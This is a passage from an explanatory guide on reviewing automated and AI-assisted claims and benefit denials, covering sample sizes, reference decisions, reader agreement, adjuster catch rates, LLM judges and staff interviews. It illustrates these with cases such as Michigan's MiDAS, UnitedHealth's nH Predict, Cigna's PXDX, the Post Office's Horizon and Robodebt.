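= 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups are the same (the *significance level*). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the *power*). The reviewer would need to read about 1,800 denials in total, which would take 1,350 hours.

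If the reviewer split the existing sample of 400 into two groups of 200, the review would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the gap. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" would then be weak evidence that there is no gap. Larger gaps can be detected with fewer cases, and about 250 in each group are enough for rates of 15% and 25%.

Small groups may not have enough denials to read. In the invented example, a group that makes up 10% of denials has only 480 in the quarter. The reviewer could combine several quarters, provided the model and the benefit rules stayed the same. Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model treats everyone equally. The reviewer should list the few most important comparisons in the plan and retest any surprising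 result elsewhere with new cases.

Starting with differences that the log already shows takes less work. DWP compared how often its advances model referred people of different ages, and how often caseworkers then rejected the request. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as people aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were 0.58 times as likely to end in a rejection. That suggests the model referred them too readily.

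The result for foreign nationals is harder to interpret. They were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and caseworkers rejected about the same share of referrals in both groups. An honest foreign applicant was therefore more than twice as likely to face a needless check, even though referrals were about equally accurate for both groups. DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal, but decided to retrain the model because of the age and nationality results. Both comparisons could also repeat caseworkers' mistakes, because a caseworker's rejection is weaker evidence than a fresh decision by an independent expert.

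DWP could not compare people by race because too few high-risk Universal Credit applicants had answered the optional questions on such characteristics. The department uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant people respond. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test.

Many US insurers hold no data on race at all. They can ask their customers and risk the same poor response, or they can estimate race from surnames and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. To take an invented example with only two groups, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. The claimant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 10,000 White people. The estimated chance that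 the claimant is Black is then:

(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

The reviewer can count the claim as 0.67 of a Black claimant's denial and 0.33 of a White claimant's when calculating each group's wrong-denial rate, rather than assigning the claimant to one group.

These estimates usually make a real gap look smaller, because each group's figures include some people from the other, so the reviewer needs more than 900 cases per group. The method may also attribute to race what is partly an effect of location, for example if the hospitals in one neighbourhood send poor records. Checking for a gap this way is still better than not checking. The insurer should keep the estimates where neither the adjusters nor the claims model can use them, since a guess about someone's race should not affect the decision on their claim.

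## How does a reviewer establish whether a decision was right?

The invented review counted 60 of 400 sampled denials as wrong because each differed from its reference decision. The people who made the reference decisions can also misread a file, so the count depends on their accuracy.

### Making a reference decision

These people, called readers here, need at least the qualifications that the original decision required. For the denied hip-fracture claim, the reader must be a clinician who knows rehabilitation. The reviewer gives readers the claim form, the records, and the policy wording and benefit rules in force on the day. The reviewer first removes the model's score and recommendation, the adjuster's notes, the denial letter and any appeal, because readers who know that a colleague refused a claim may look for reasons to agree.

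Readers will still guess the original result if every file they are given is a denial. The hypothetical sample also contains 700 paid claims, so the reviewer can mix those with the denials.

Readers should use only the information the insurer had when it made the decision. The hospital sent the surgeon's order in May, so it belongs in the reader's file even though the intake tool skipped that page. A letter the surgeon wrote in June does not belong there, and neither does the news that the patient later recovered well at home. Once the reader has recorded a verdict on the quality of the decision, the reviewer can show them the later evidence and ask whether the insurer owes the claimant money now.

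The possible verdicts should include "ask for more information" as well as full payment, part payment and denial. Otherwise, readers have to guess when a file contains too little information, and some will habitually guess in the insurer's favour.

Two readers decide each claim independently. If they disagree, a third decides it without knowing what the others decided. The 300 hours set aside for 400 denials cover only one reading of each. Two readings, with a third for one claim in ten, would take 630 hours. To save time, a reviewer can give only a random 100 of the 400 to a second reader, which adds 75 hours to the 300 and shows how far one reader's verdicts can be trusted.

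A second reader who sees only the claims that the first would have paid can remove false findings of error but can't catch the wrong denials that the first reader missed. Limiting the second reading this way may seem more efficient, but it makes the model look better than it is.

### How often readers agree

Suppose two readers decide the same 100 denied claims:

| Invented double reading | Second reader pays | Second reader denies | Total |
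|---|---|---|---|
| First reader pays | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| First reader denies | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 90 claims, which sounds impressive. But both readers deny most claims, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved. The chance that both would pay a claim if their decisions were unrelated is 0.16 × 0.14, and the chance that both would deny it is 0.84 × 0.86. The expected agreement is therefore:

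0.0224 + 0.7224 = 0.745

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Any pass mark is a convention, and kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each reader had paid half the claims and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

For a claims review, the 10 disagreements matter more than the kappa. Both readers would have paid another 10 claims, so the wrong-denial rate in this group could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how the third reader settles the disagreements. That whole range exceeds the plan's 5% limit, so the third reader's decisions can't change the main finding. If the limit had been 15%, they would have determined whether the model passed.

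The reviewer should also read the ten files. If the decision in most of them depends on whether "daily therapy" includes weekends, the insurer has an unclear rule, and its adjusters are probably applying it inconsistently too.

### How readers' mistakes affect the result

Two readers can agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from the same manual. One of them should therefore come from outside the claims department, preferably from outside the company.

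Even a small error rate among readers can distort the result when most denials are correct. Suppose the final reference decisions identify 90% of the wrong denials and uphold 95% of the correct ones. If p is the true wrong-denial rate, the review will on average report:

0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

If the model never recommends a wrong denial and adjusters never add one, p is 0, but the reported rate is 5%. The readers' mistakes alone would put the model at the plan's limit. If the true rate is 5%, the reported rate is about 9%, and roughly half of the denials reported as wrong are correct.

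The same equation can be turned around to correct a result. For the reported 15%:

p = (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 11.8%

That is about 565 wrong denials in the quarter instead of 720. The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates it uses. To estimate them, the reviewer can have a senior panel decide about 100 of the same files slowly and with discussion. The panel will also make mistakes, so the reviewer should not claim to distinguish a flawless model from one that gets 2% of its denials wrong.

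### Michigan's re-examination of fraud findings

A Michigan state agency had to redo tens of thousands of decisions made with MiDAS, a computer system it used from October 2013 to August 2015 to identify fraud in unemployment claims and assess penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the fraud findings checked in a first review were wrong. Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the count as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

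The well-known 93% figure describes only that first batch. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed. The numbers of reversals and the combined rate below are calculated from its percentages.

| Original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
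|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the first batch consisted entirely of computer-only cases and its results stood, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases, so the first batch was a poor guide to the rest even though it contained over 20,000 cases. Including the 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals, the final review covered 67,739 cases, about 14,000 more than the 53,633 first reported. The agency did not explain the difference in its announcement.

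"Wrong" also has a narrower meaning here than many summaries suggest. The agency asked first whether the person had been overpaid and then whether they had intended to commit fraud. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. A review that checked only for overpayment would have upheld many of those cases. The fraud findings still did serious harm. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, and the University of Michigan (2024) describes a later $20 million settlement for people the system had accused.

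The agency was also checking its own work, which is usually a reason to suspect that it reversed too few findings. But it reversed some findings because evidence was missing, without establishing that the person was innocent. That seems fair for an accusation of fraud, which the agency should have to prove, but someone claiming a benefit usually has to show that they qualify. A review plan should specify what readers do when neither side can prove its case.

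### The model, the file or the rule

To fix the system behind a wrong decision, a reviewer needs to know why the decision was wrong. The model may have produced the wrong result from a complete file, the file may have been incomplete, or the organisation may have given the model a bad rule.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. The agency did not sort the reasons by type of fault, so the last column is an interpretation.

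| Reason for reversal | Share | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | Rule |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | Incomplete file |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Incomplete file |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Model or calculation |
| The state's hearings body returned the case | 0.5% | Unclear |

Suppose a woman earns $3,900 in the first three weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other ten. Averaged over all thirteen weeks, her wages come to $300 a week, so she wrongly appears to have worked the whole time she was claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. Retraining the model would not have fixed this, because the agency itself had chosen to average the wages.

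A reader who followed the agency's manual would have made the same mistake and upheld the finding. Reference decisions should therefore apply the law and the insurance policy, and follow an internal guideline only where it agrees with them. If the policy excludes something a reader thinks it should cover, the denial is still correct, and the reviewer can report that concern separately.

MiDAS also worked from incomplete files. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a major data-import fault that meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

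When a model recommends denying a claim and the file is missing a document, the reviewer can look for the cause by adding the document and running the file through the same version of the model again. If the model no longer recommends denial, the missing document was the problem. If it still does, the reviewer checks the rule it applied, and if the rule was correct, the fault is in the model. A language model needs several runs because its output can vary on the same file.

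Some cases involve more than one fault. The intake tool skipped the surgeon's order in the hip-fracture case, but a better claims model might have detected that the discharge summary stopped mid-sentence and requested the rest. The reviewer should record both faults, because fixing the intake tool won't help when a hospital leaves out a page.

### Why appeals are a poor substitute

Appeal results don't show how often the insurer wrongly denies claims, although they are already available and reference decisions take hundreds of hours. In the invented quarter, half of the appeals succeeded, but the wrong-denial rate estimated from reference decisions was 15%. The 120 successful appeals also amounted to only a sixth of the estimated 720 wrong denials, so counting reversals would miss most of them.

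Both distortions arise because few people appeal and those who do are unusual. If all 120 claimants who won their appeals were wrongly denied and all 120 who lost were rightly denied, then about 17% of wrongly denied claimants appealed, compared with 3% of rightly denied ones. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or a doctor willing to write letters, and less likely if they are very ill.

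An appeal can also bring in new evidence, so the insurer may be right to pay even though its original denial was reasonable. The Michigan agency noted that appeals often include facts it had not received before.

A reversal rate can also understate the problem. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. When the agency re-examined fraud findings that had not been appealed, it reversed 70%. The comparison is loose because the 41% also covers other kinds of decision, but an agency that relied on its appeal results could easily have underestimated the problem.

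### The 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known error rate in AI claims work comes from appeals. In a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used a model called nH Predict despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. The model compares a patient with six million others in a database to predict how much post-acute care the patient will need.

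Later in the complaint, the plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that the insurer or a judge reverses over 90% of claim denials. The phrase means that they believe this but don't claim to know it first-hand. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study they cite for that figure covers plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage.

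Even if both figures were right and every appeal reached the correct result, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because no one would appeal 99.8% of denials.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that, across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won over 80% of those appeals. On the same assumptions, at least about 10% of denials were wrong. That error rate is a serious problem, and it is much better supported than the 90% figure. Neither figure measures the model's accuracy, which would require comparing the days of care it predicted with the days patients needed.

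UnitedHealth disputes the allegation. A spokesperson for naviHealth, the subsidiary that developed the model, told CBS News (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*) that the tool is a guide for care and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% error rate and says the plaintiffs' figure for reversed denials appears to come from the whole Medicare Advantage market.

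The court has not decided who is right about the figure, and it may not need to. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge let two contract claims proceed in February 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, describes the central question as whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. A patient could win on that point even if the denial was medically correct. The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that nobody completes the process. If that is true, some of the reversals in the appeal figures reflect legal tactics more than the merits of the denial.

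The March order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the model's design, its use and its oversight by UnitedHealth's AI review board, but not the source code or data. As of early September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request certification and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may be postponed, because at a hearing on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others.

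### Whether adjusters catch the model's mistakes

A reviewer can also test the promise that a person decides, usually starting with override rates. Insurance Thought Leadership notes that guidance from the US standards agency NIST recommends keeping statistics on them. To interpret the invented 4% override rate, the reviewer needs to know how many recommendations adjusters should have overridden.

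Based on the sample, about 720 of the 4,800 denials were wrong, and about 180 of the 200 overrides were right. So the model made about 900 wrong denial recommendations, and adjusters caught 180 of them, a *catch rate* of 20%. The insurer could truthfully tell the board that "a human reviews every denial", even though adjusters let through four out of five wrong recommendations. The catch rate is therefore more useful than the override rate.

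A reviewer can find the worst problems from the time spent on each case, without any reference decisions. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the health insurer Cigna that compares each treatment with a list of diagnoses the company accepts for it. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they could submit 50 denials in ten seconds.

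Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It declined to answer further questions.

An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that no doctor read the medical records, which could itself be a breach in many states. It doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since a treatment may fall outside the coverage. It also means that the list effectively determined the decisions, so a reviewer should examine the list first. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, it estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year. If that entry was too strict, every one of those denials could have matched the list and still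 been wrong.

Longer times are harder to interpret, because an adjuster may leave a file open over lunch. The reviewer can time a few careful readings to find a realistic minimum, then count the denials that took less time. The reviewer can also check whether the adjuster opened the medical records.

### Planted cases and deference to advice

The reviewer can test adjusters directly by adding claims with known answers to the adjusters' ordinary work. Closed claims with settled reference decisions are suitable once the reviewer changes the names and dates. In some of these claims, the model's recommendation is deliberately wrong. If adjusters catch 12 of 50 wrong recommendations, the catch rate is 24%, with a 95% range of about 14% to 37%.

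The test should also include correct recommendations, because otherwise an adjuster who overrides everything will get a perfect score. Some errors should be obvious and others subtle, and the cases should arrive on busy days as well as quiet ones. The software must block any real payment or letter that a test case would trigger. Staff should know that the insurer runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. Managers should not use the results to discipline individuals, because adjusters would then spend their time trying to spot the fake claims.

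A low catch rate may reflect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, or, more simply, reviewers may be applying the same mistaken rule as the computer. In Michigan, the agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. The investigators may have deferred to the computer, or they may have checked each case carefully and reached the same wrong answer. Among the early reversals in roughly this group, 72% involved averaged wages, and the investigators were presumably following the agency's practice of averaging them. The reversal rate was lower for these findings than for those the computer made alone, but that does not prove that the investigators prevented errors, because the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases.

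A controlled trial can separate deference from these other causes. The adjuster first records a decision without the model's recommendation, then sees it and may change their mind. The reviewer compares both decisions with the reference decision. These are invented results from 300 claims:

| Before seeing the recommendation | Claims | Adjuster switches to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adjuster right, model wrong | 40 | 16 |
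| Adjuster wrong, model right | 50 | 30 |
| Adjuster and model agree | 210 | Not applicable |

The recommendation corrected 30 decisions and made 16 correct ones wrong, so it helped overall. Some deference is therefore desirable, because an adjuster who never followed the model would gain nothing from it. But the new mistakes could still do more harm than the corrections prevented. If most of the 30 corrections stopped small overpayments and most of the 16 new mistakes denied someone treatment, the insurer should probably stop showing denial recommendations.

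People may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just committed to, so this trial may understate how much adjusters defer to the model in ordinary work. Hiding the recommendation in randomly chosen claims avoids that problem, but it can't show which individual decisions the recommendation changed.

### Using a language model as a judge

Having a language model judge the sampled claims can also save reading time. It is most suitable for questions whose answers are in the file, such as whether the denial letter gives the same reason as the adjuster's note. Whether a frail patient needs two more weeks of therapy is much harder to judge, and a person should make the final decision.

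The judge should be a different model from the one under review, preferably from another vendor, because a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes. It should receive the same stripped file as the human readers. The reviewer also shouldn't train it on the insurer's past decisions, because it would then tend to approve the denials that the review is meant to question. KFF Health News reports that Michelle Mello, a co-author of recent Stanford research on AI in coverage decisions generally, warned that AI trained on a system with many wrongful denials could replicate that system or make it worse, though her team also found real benefits.

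To calibrate the judge, the reviewer compares its verdicts with reference decisions on a random sample. The reviewer should settle the judge's instructions on other claims first, because instructions adjusted to fit the sample will make the judge look better than it is. In the invented review, the comparison covers the 400 denials:

| Invented calibration | Judge finds the denial wrong | Judge finds it right | Total |
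|---|---|---|---|
| Reference decision: wrong | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Reference decision: right | 34 | 306 | 340 |
| Total | 82 | 318 | 400 |

The judge agrees with the reference decision on 88.5% of claims, and kappa is 0.61, the same as for the two human readers. It still can't simply replace one of them, because it marks many correct denials as wrong and would put the wrong-denial rate at 20.5% instead of 15%.

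Suppose the judge then reads all 4,800 denials and marks 1,056 (22%) as wrong. In the sample, the judge's rate was 5.5 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 16.5%, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. The 400 human readings alone already gave a margin of 3.5 points, so the judge's 4,800 verdicts make the estimate of the error rate only slightly more precise. A more accurate judge or a better statistical correction would help more, but the human readings would still be necessary.

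The judge is much more useful for finding people the insurer owes money. In the sample, 48 of the 82 denials it flagged as wrong (59%) were wrong. If human readers reviewed all 1,056 denials it flagged, they could expect to find about 620 wrong ones in roughly 800 hours, compared with about 160 among the same number of randomly chosen denials. The judge would still miss about a fifth of the wrong denials, so the insurer should not refuse an appeal on the grounds that the judge did not flag the denial.

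The reviewer needs to repeat the calibration whenever the judge's vendor updates the model, and check it separately for important groups of claims. A judge that is accurate on typed hospital reports may be much less accurate on handwritten notes from small clinics, and its average score would not show this. If the judge and the human readers keep disagreeing about one kind of claim, someone senior should read those files before anyone assumes that the judge is wrong.

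## What can staff tell a reviewer that the records cannot?

In the invented hip-fracture claim, adjuster 31 denied treatment after ninety seconds without opening the full file. Suppose staff tell the reviewer that hardly anyone on the team opens it, because it takes forty seconds to load and the department expects forty decisions an hour. The log records the ninety seconds and the unopened link, but not the loading time or the quota. The reviewer can check both in an afternoon, and a faster server now looks like a better remedy than more training.

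### What the logs leave out

Staff who find a system unreliable often correct its results themselves. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) cites research on social workers who overrode an AI call-screening tool to reduce disparities in outcomes. Overrides leave a record, but many workarounds don't. Suppose an adjuster keeps a private list of hospitals whose forms the intake tool misreads, and her team checks those forms by hand. The claims come out right, so a reviewer who samples them will conclude that the tool reads the forms well. Once she retires and nobody updates the list, the errors will start to appear in the claims.

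Adjusters may also choose an input to get a particular result. If the model recommends payment for patients who cannot walk, an adjuster may enter the code for "cannot walk" for a patient who can walk with help, because the adjuster thinks the patient deserves treatment. The log stores that code like any other.

Some faults never reach the system owner. If reporting a frozen screen takes twenty minutes and restarting the program takes two, most people will restart it. The number of reports then falls, and the system owner may mistake this for an improvement.

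The vendor's staff may know of changes that the insurer does not. An engineer might adjust a setting or correct a batch of claims by hand after a fault, and the version number in the insurer's log would stay the same.

Managers can also set targets that no claims system stores. For instance, a manager may say in a meeting that anyone who overrides the model more than 5% of the time will have to explain why. The log will then show fewer overrides, but not the reason for the drop.

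### naviHealth's length-of-stay targets

naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict model, gave its case managers a target of this kind. In 2022, it told them to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 3% of the number of days the model predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed this to 1%. The figures come from internal documents that the health-news outlet STAT obtained, according to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal.

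STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, describe a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, for whom a 1% margin would be about four hours. The target makes more sense as an average, and *Denied by AI*, an Online Journalism Awards entry about STAT's series, does call it an overall target. If a case manager had 50 such patients (an invented caseload), their predicted stays would total 830 days, and the margin for the whole group would be about eight days. One patient who needed nine extra days would exceed that margin, unless others went home early.

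The company has repeatedly denied that the model makes coverage decisions. Spokesperson Aaron Albright said its predictions "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In July, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about its denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *Senators press healthcare insurers over denials* quotes the insurer as saying, "We do not use AI for clinical denials."

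These replies and the staff accounts could both be accurate, because the replies concern who makes the coverage decision and the accounts concern pressure on the people who prepare it. A physician can sign every denial and still rely on the prediction. Physician reviewers at naviHealth deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists, which summarises STAT's series. Ross and Herman also describe a record in which a medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. The denial followed two days later.

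One record can't show how common this was, but a reviewer inside the company could search all the denial notes for mentions of the predicted stay. They could also compare actual stays with predicted ones before and after the target changed from 3% to 1%. If the gap shrank right after the change and the model stayed the same, the target probably influenced when patients went home.

### Whom to ask, and what they stand to gain or lose

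| Who | What they may know | Why their account may be slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusters | Workarounds, quotas, what the screen leaves out | They may blame the model for their own mistakes, or fear that it will replace them |
| Developers | Known weaknesses, tests they skipped, why the threshold is 0.80 | They built the model and may prefer to blame the data |
| Complaints staff | The same problem from many claimants, including people who never appeal | They hear only from people who complain, and may have targets for closing cases |
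| Vendor staff | Unannounced updates, manual corrections, the same fault at other insurers | Their employer could lose the contract |
| Former staff | What they did not dare to say earlier, and how things worked before a change | They may hold a grudge or feel loyal, and their memories are older |

A staff member's personal interest is a reason to check what they say, not to ignore it. One former naviHealth employee told STAT that the company fired her for missing the length-of-stay target and for falling behind on paperwork. She had an obvious reason to criticise the target, but the internal documents confirm that the target existed.

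The UK Post Office's review of Horizon shows what can happen when a reviewer relies on the wrong people. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI, and Fujitsu supplied it for Post Office branches. According to Payne (2023), between 2000 and 2014 prosecutors used its data against more than 700 subpostmasters, the people who run the branches. Some said the software had created the shortfalls in their accounts.

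In *Horizon* (2010), Rod Ismay responded to complaints about the Post Office's Horizon software with what he described as an objective internal review. He was the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, so his department depended on Horizon's figures. Computer Weekly reports that a public inquiry later heard he had not investigated the alleged software problems and had only asked the IT team and staff whether the system was okay.

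Fujitsu support staff could change branch accounts in Horizon remotely, in ways that subpostmasters might not see, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*. Yet Ismay assured senior managers that Horizon had no "backdoors" and that only people in a branch could enter or accept transactions. A reviewer could have disproved this in an hour by asking the support staff to show how they had corrected the last five branch accounts.

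Ismay attached a paper by a senior Fujitsu engineer, but it described only equipment failures, such as a broken terminal or a lost connection, so it could not show whether the software made mistakes while the equipment was working.

Fujitsu's staff had also confirmed one software fault, which Ismay reported. Sometimes a transaction kept the details of the previous one, and some branches found out only when a customer complained about being asked to pay a bill they had already paid. Incidents went back to 2005. The Post Office had blamed the barcode scanners until Fujitsu traced the problem to the software. A more suspicious reviewer might have asked what else the Post Office had misdiagnosed. Ismay concluded that the fault did not undermine Horizon as a whole, partly because it did not seem to have arisen in the legal cases.

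He also treated successful prosecutions as support for the system. Since 2005, 230 criminal cases had gone to court and 169 had ended in a guilty verdict. But the Post Office focused on Horizon's transaction logs in court, so the verdicts were weak evidence that the logs were right.

Ismay argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. He wrote that all the Post Office's criminal prosecutions would have to stop if people thought it doubted its own system. In a covering email (Breeden, Hobbs and Ismay, 2010, *Horizon Integrity*), he wrote that the report "continues to support our premise" about Horizon's integrity, and asked colleagues to bin the earlier drafts. A reviewer should keep old drafts, even though many offices discard them, because they show which findings changed after the system owner commented. According to Payne, Ismay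 has denied that the report was a whitewash, but has admitted that it "could look imbalanced" and that it was a chance to discover the problems a decade earlier.

### Choosing people and interviewing them

The reviewer should pick interviewees from the payroll list, because a manager who chooses them may send the people least likely to complain. Most of the choices should be random. Suppose the invented insurer has 60 adjusters and 12 of them use a certain workaround. Ten random interviews have a 91% chance of including at least one of the 12. If only one adjuster knows about a fault, the chance of interviewing that person is one in six, so the reviewer should also choose a few people deliberately. Good candidates include the adjusters with the most and fewest overrides, anyone who recently transferred out of the team, and the person colleagues ask for help when the system goes wrong.

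Line managers should not attend the interviews or see the notes. One reviewer can ask the questions while another takes notes, and the employee can correct them afterwards. An audio recording would be more accurate, but it may make people say less.

The interview should start with open questions. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in audits because they encourage box-ticking. A question like "Do you read the full file before you deny a claim?" also has an obvious right answer. The reviewer will learn more by asking the adjuster to describe the last denial they felt unsure about, or what new colleagues learn in their first month that isn't in the manual. The reviewer can ask developers to describe the last fault they fixed and how they found out about it.

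Next, the employee works through three or four real claims while the reviewer watches. This can reveal habits that people no longer notice and so forget to mention, such as copying a figure into a private spreadsheet. Most people work more carefully when watched, so the reviewer should compare the time the employee takes with their usual times in the log. A developer can also show how a change gets from their computer into the live system, and whether anyone has to approve it.

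The reviewer should bring up specific records last. If the reviewer opens with the ninety-second denial, adjuster 31 will know what the reviewer suspects and may talk about nothing else. Waiting also lets the reviewer test the adjuster's account against the record. If the adjuster has just said that they always open the full file, the reviewer can ask why the log shows an unopened link. The explanation may be innocent. Perhaps a colleague had the file open at the next desk and the two decided the claim together.

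### Confidentiality and retaliation

A reviewer who promises complete secrecy will probably have to break the promise. The reviewer can agree to leave names out of the report and not to show the notes to the employee's manager. But a court or regulator may be able to demand those notes, and the reviewer can't keep quiet about a fault that is stopping people from getting treatment. Employees should know these limits before they start talking.

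Leaving out a name also doesn't always hide who spoke. If one adjuster handles all the burn claims, any finding about how staff handle burn claims points to her. The reviewer should warn her of this, then try to prove the same finding from the log so the report doesn't have to mention an interview.

Sometimes a company lawyer conducts the interview, usually because the company expects a lawsuit or suspects misconduct. In the US, the lawyer should begin with an *Upjohn warning*, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case, which explains that the lawyer represents the company and not the employee. Attorney-client privilege protects the conversation from disclosure, but the privilege belongs to the company. The company can therefore tell others, including the government, what the employee said without asking the employee.

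Lawyers usually also ask the employee to keep the conversation confidential. The privilege covers the conversation, not the underlying facts, so the lawyer should say that the employee can still report those facts to a regulator. A warning like this makes most people more careful about what they say. For routine interviews, it seems better to leave the lawyer out and accept that an opponent may obtain the notes more easily in a later lawsuit.

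Fear of retaliation can silence staff even when the company has a policy against it. Dismissal is the most visible form, but a manager can also give someone worse shifts, harder claims or a lukewarm appraisal, and each may look reasonable on its own.

The reviewer can help protect staff from retaliation by interviewing enough people that an invitation doesn't single anyone out, and by giving the list of interviewees only to the board's audit committee. For the following year, the personnel department sends the committee every dismissal, demotion, transfer and poor appraisal in the claims department. The committee checks them against its list before they take effect, so the personnel department doesn't need to know who spoke. The reviewer can also call the interviewees after three months to ask whether anything has changed, because the personnel files won't show that a manager has stopped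 inviting someone to meetings.

### How much to announce

If staff know about the review in advance, they can look for examples, save screenshots and remember which colleague dealt with a fault last year. But managers can also rehearse answers, and adjusters can add missing notes to old files. A surprise review prevents the rehearsing and the late notes, but it may miss the one person who understands the problem, because they are on holiday or never hear about the review.

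The reviewer can get most of both benefits by copying the logs and drawing the sample before announcing the review, so that nobody can change the evidence. They then tell the whole department that the claims model is under review, which months the review covers and how to contact the reviewer. They don't say which claims are in the sample, who will be interviewed or what the questions are. If possible, they interview everyone from the same team on the same day, so that people have less time to compare answers.

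Suppose the median time adjusters spend on a denial rises from ninety seconds in the week before the review is announced to four minutes in the week after. They evidently know how to check a claim more carefully, and the reviewer can ask what normally prevents them.

### Employees whom nobody asked

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years after frontline staff began warning about it. The government used it from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over every fortnight of the year, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. People who had worked for only part of the year could therefore appear to have hidden income. Michigan's agency made much the same mistake with quarterly wages.

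Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw how the averaging affected individual cases. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that she raised her concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, and emailed the head of the department in February 2017. She retired that July after her warnings went unheeded, The Canberra Times reports. Riotact (2023) quotes an anonymous submission in which another employee wrote that managers had threatened staff who wanted to take the matter further and told them to "shut up and just do our job".

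The averaging paused in 2017 but otherwise continued until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of it did not comply with the law. A proper investigation of Taylor's first messages might have exposed the problem more than three years earlier. According to The New Daily (2024), the public service commissioner later found that the department's former head, Kathryn Campbell, had failed to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints and had created a culture that prevented scrutiny. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

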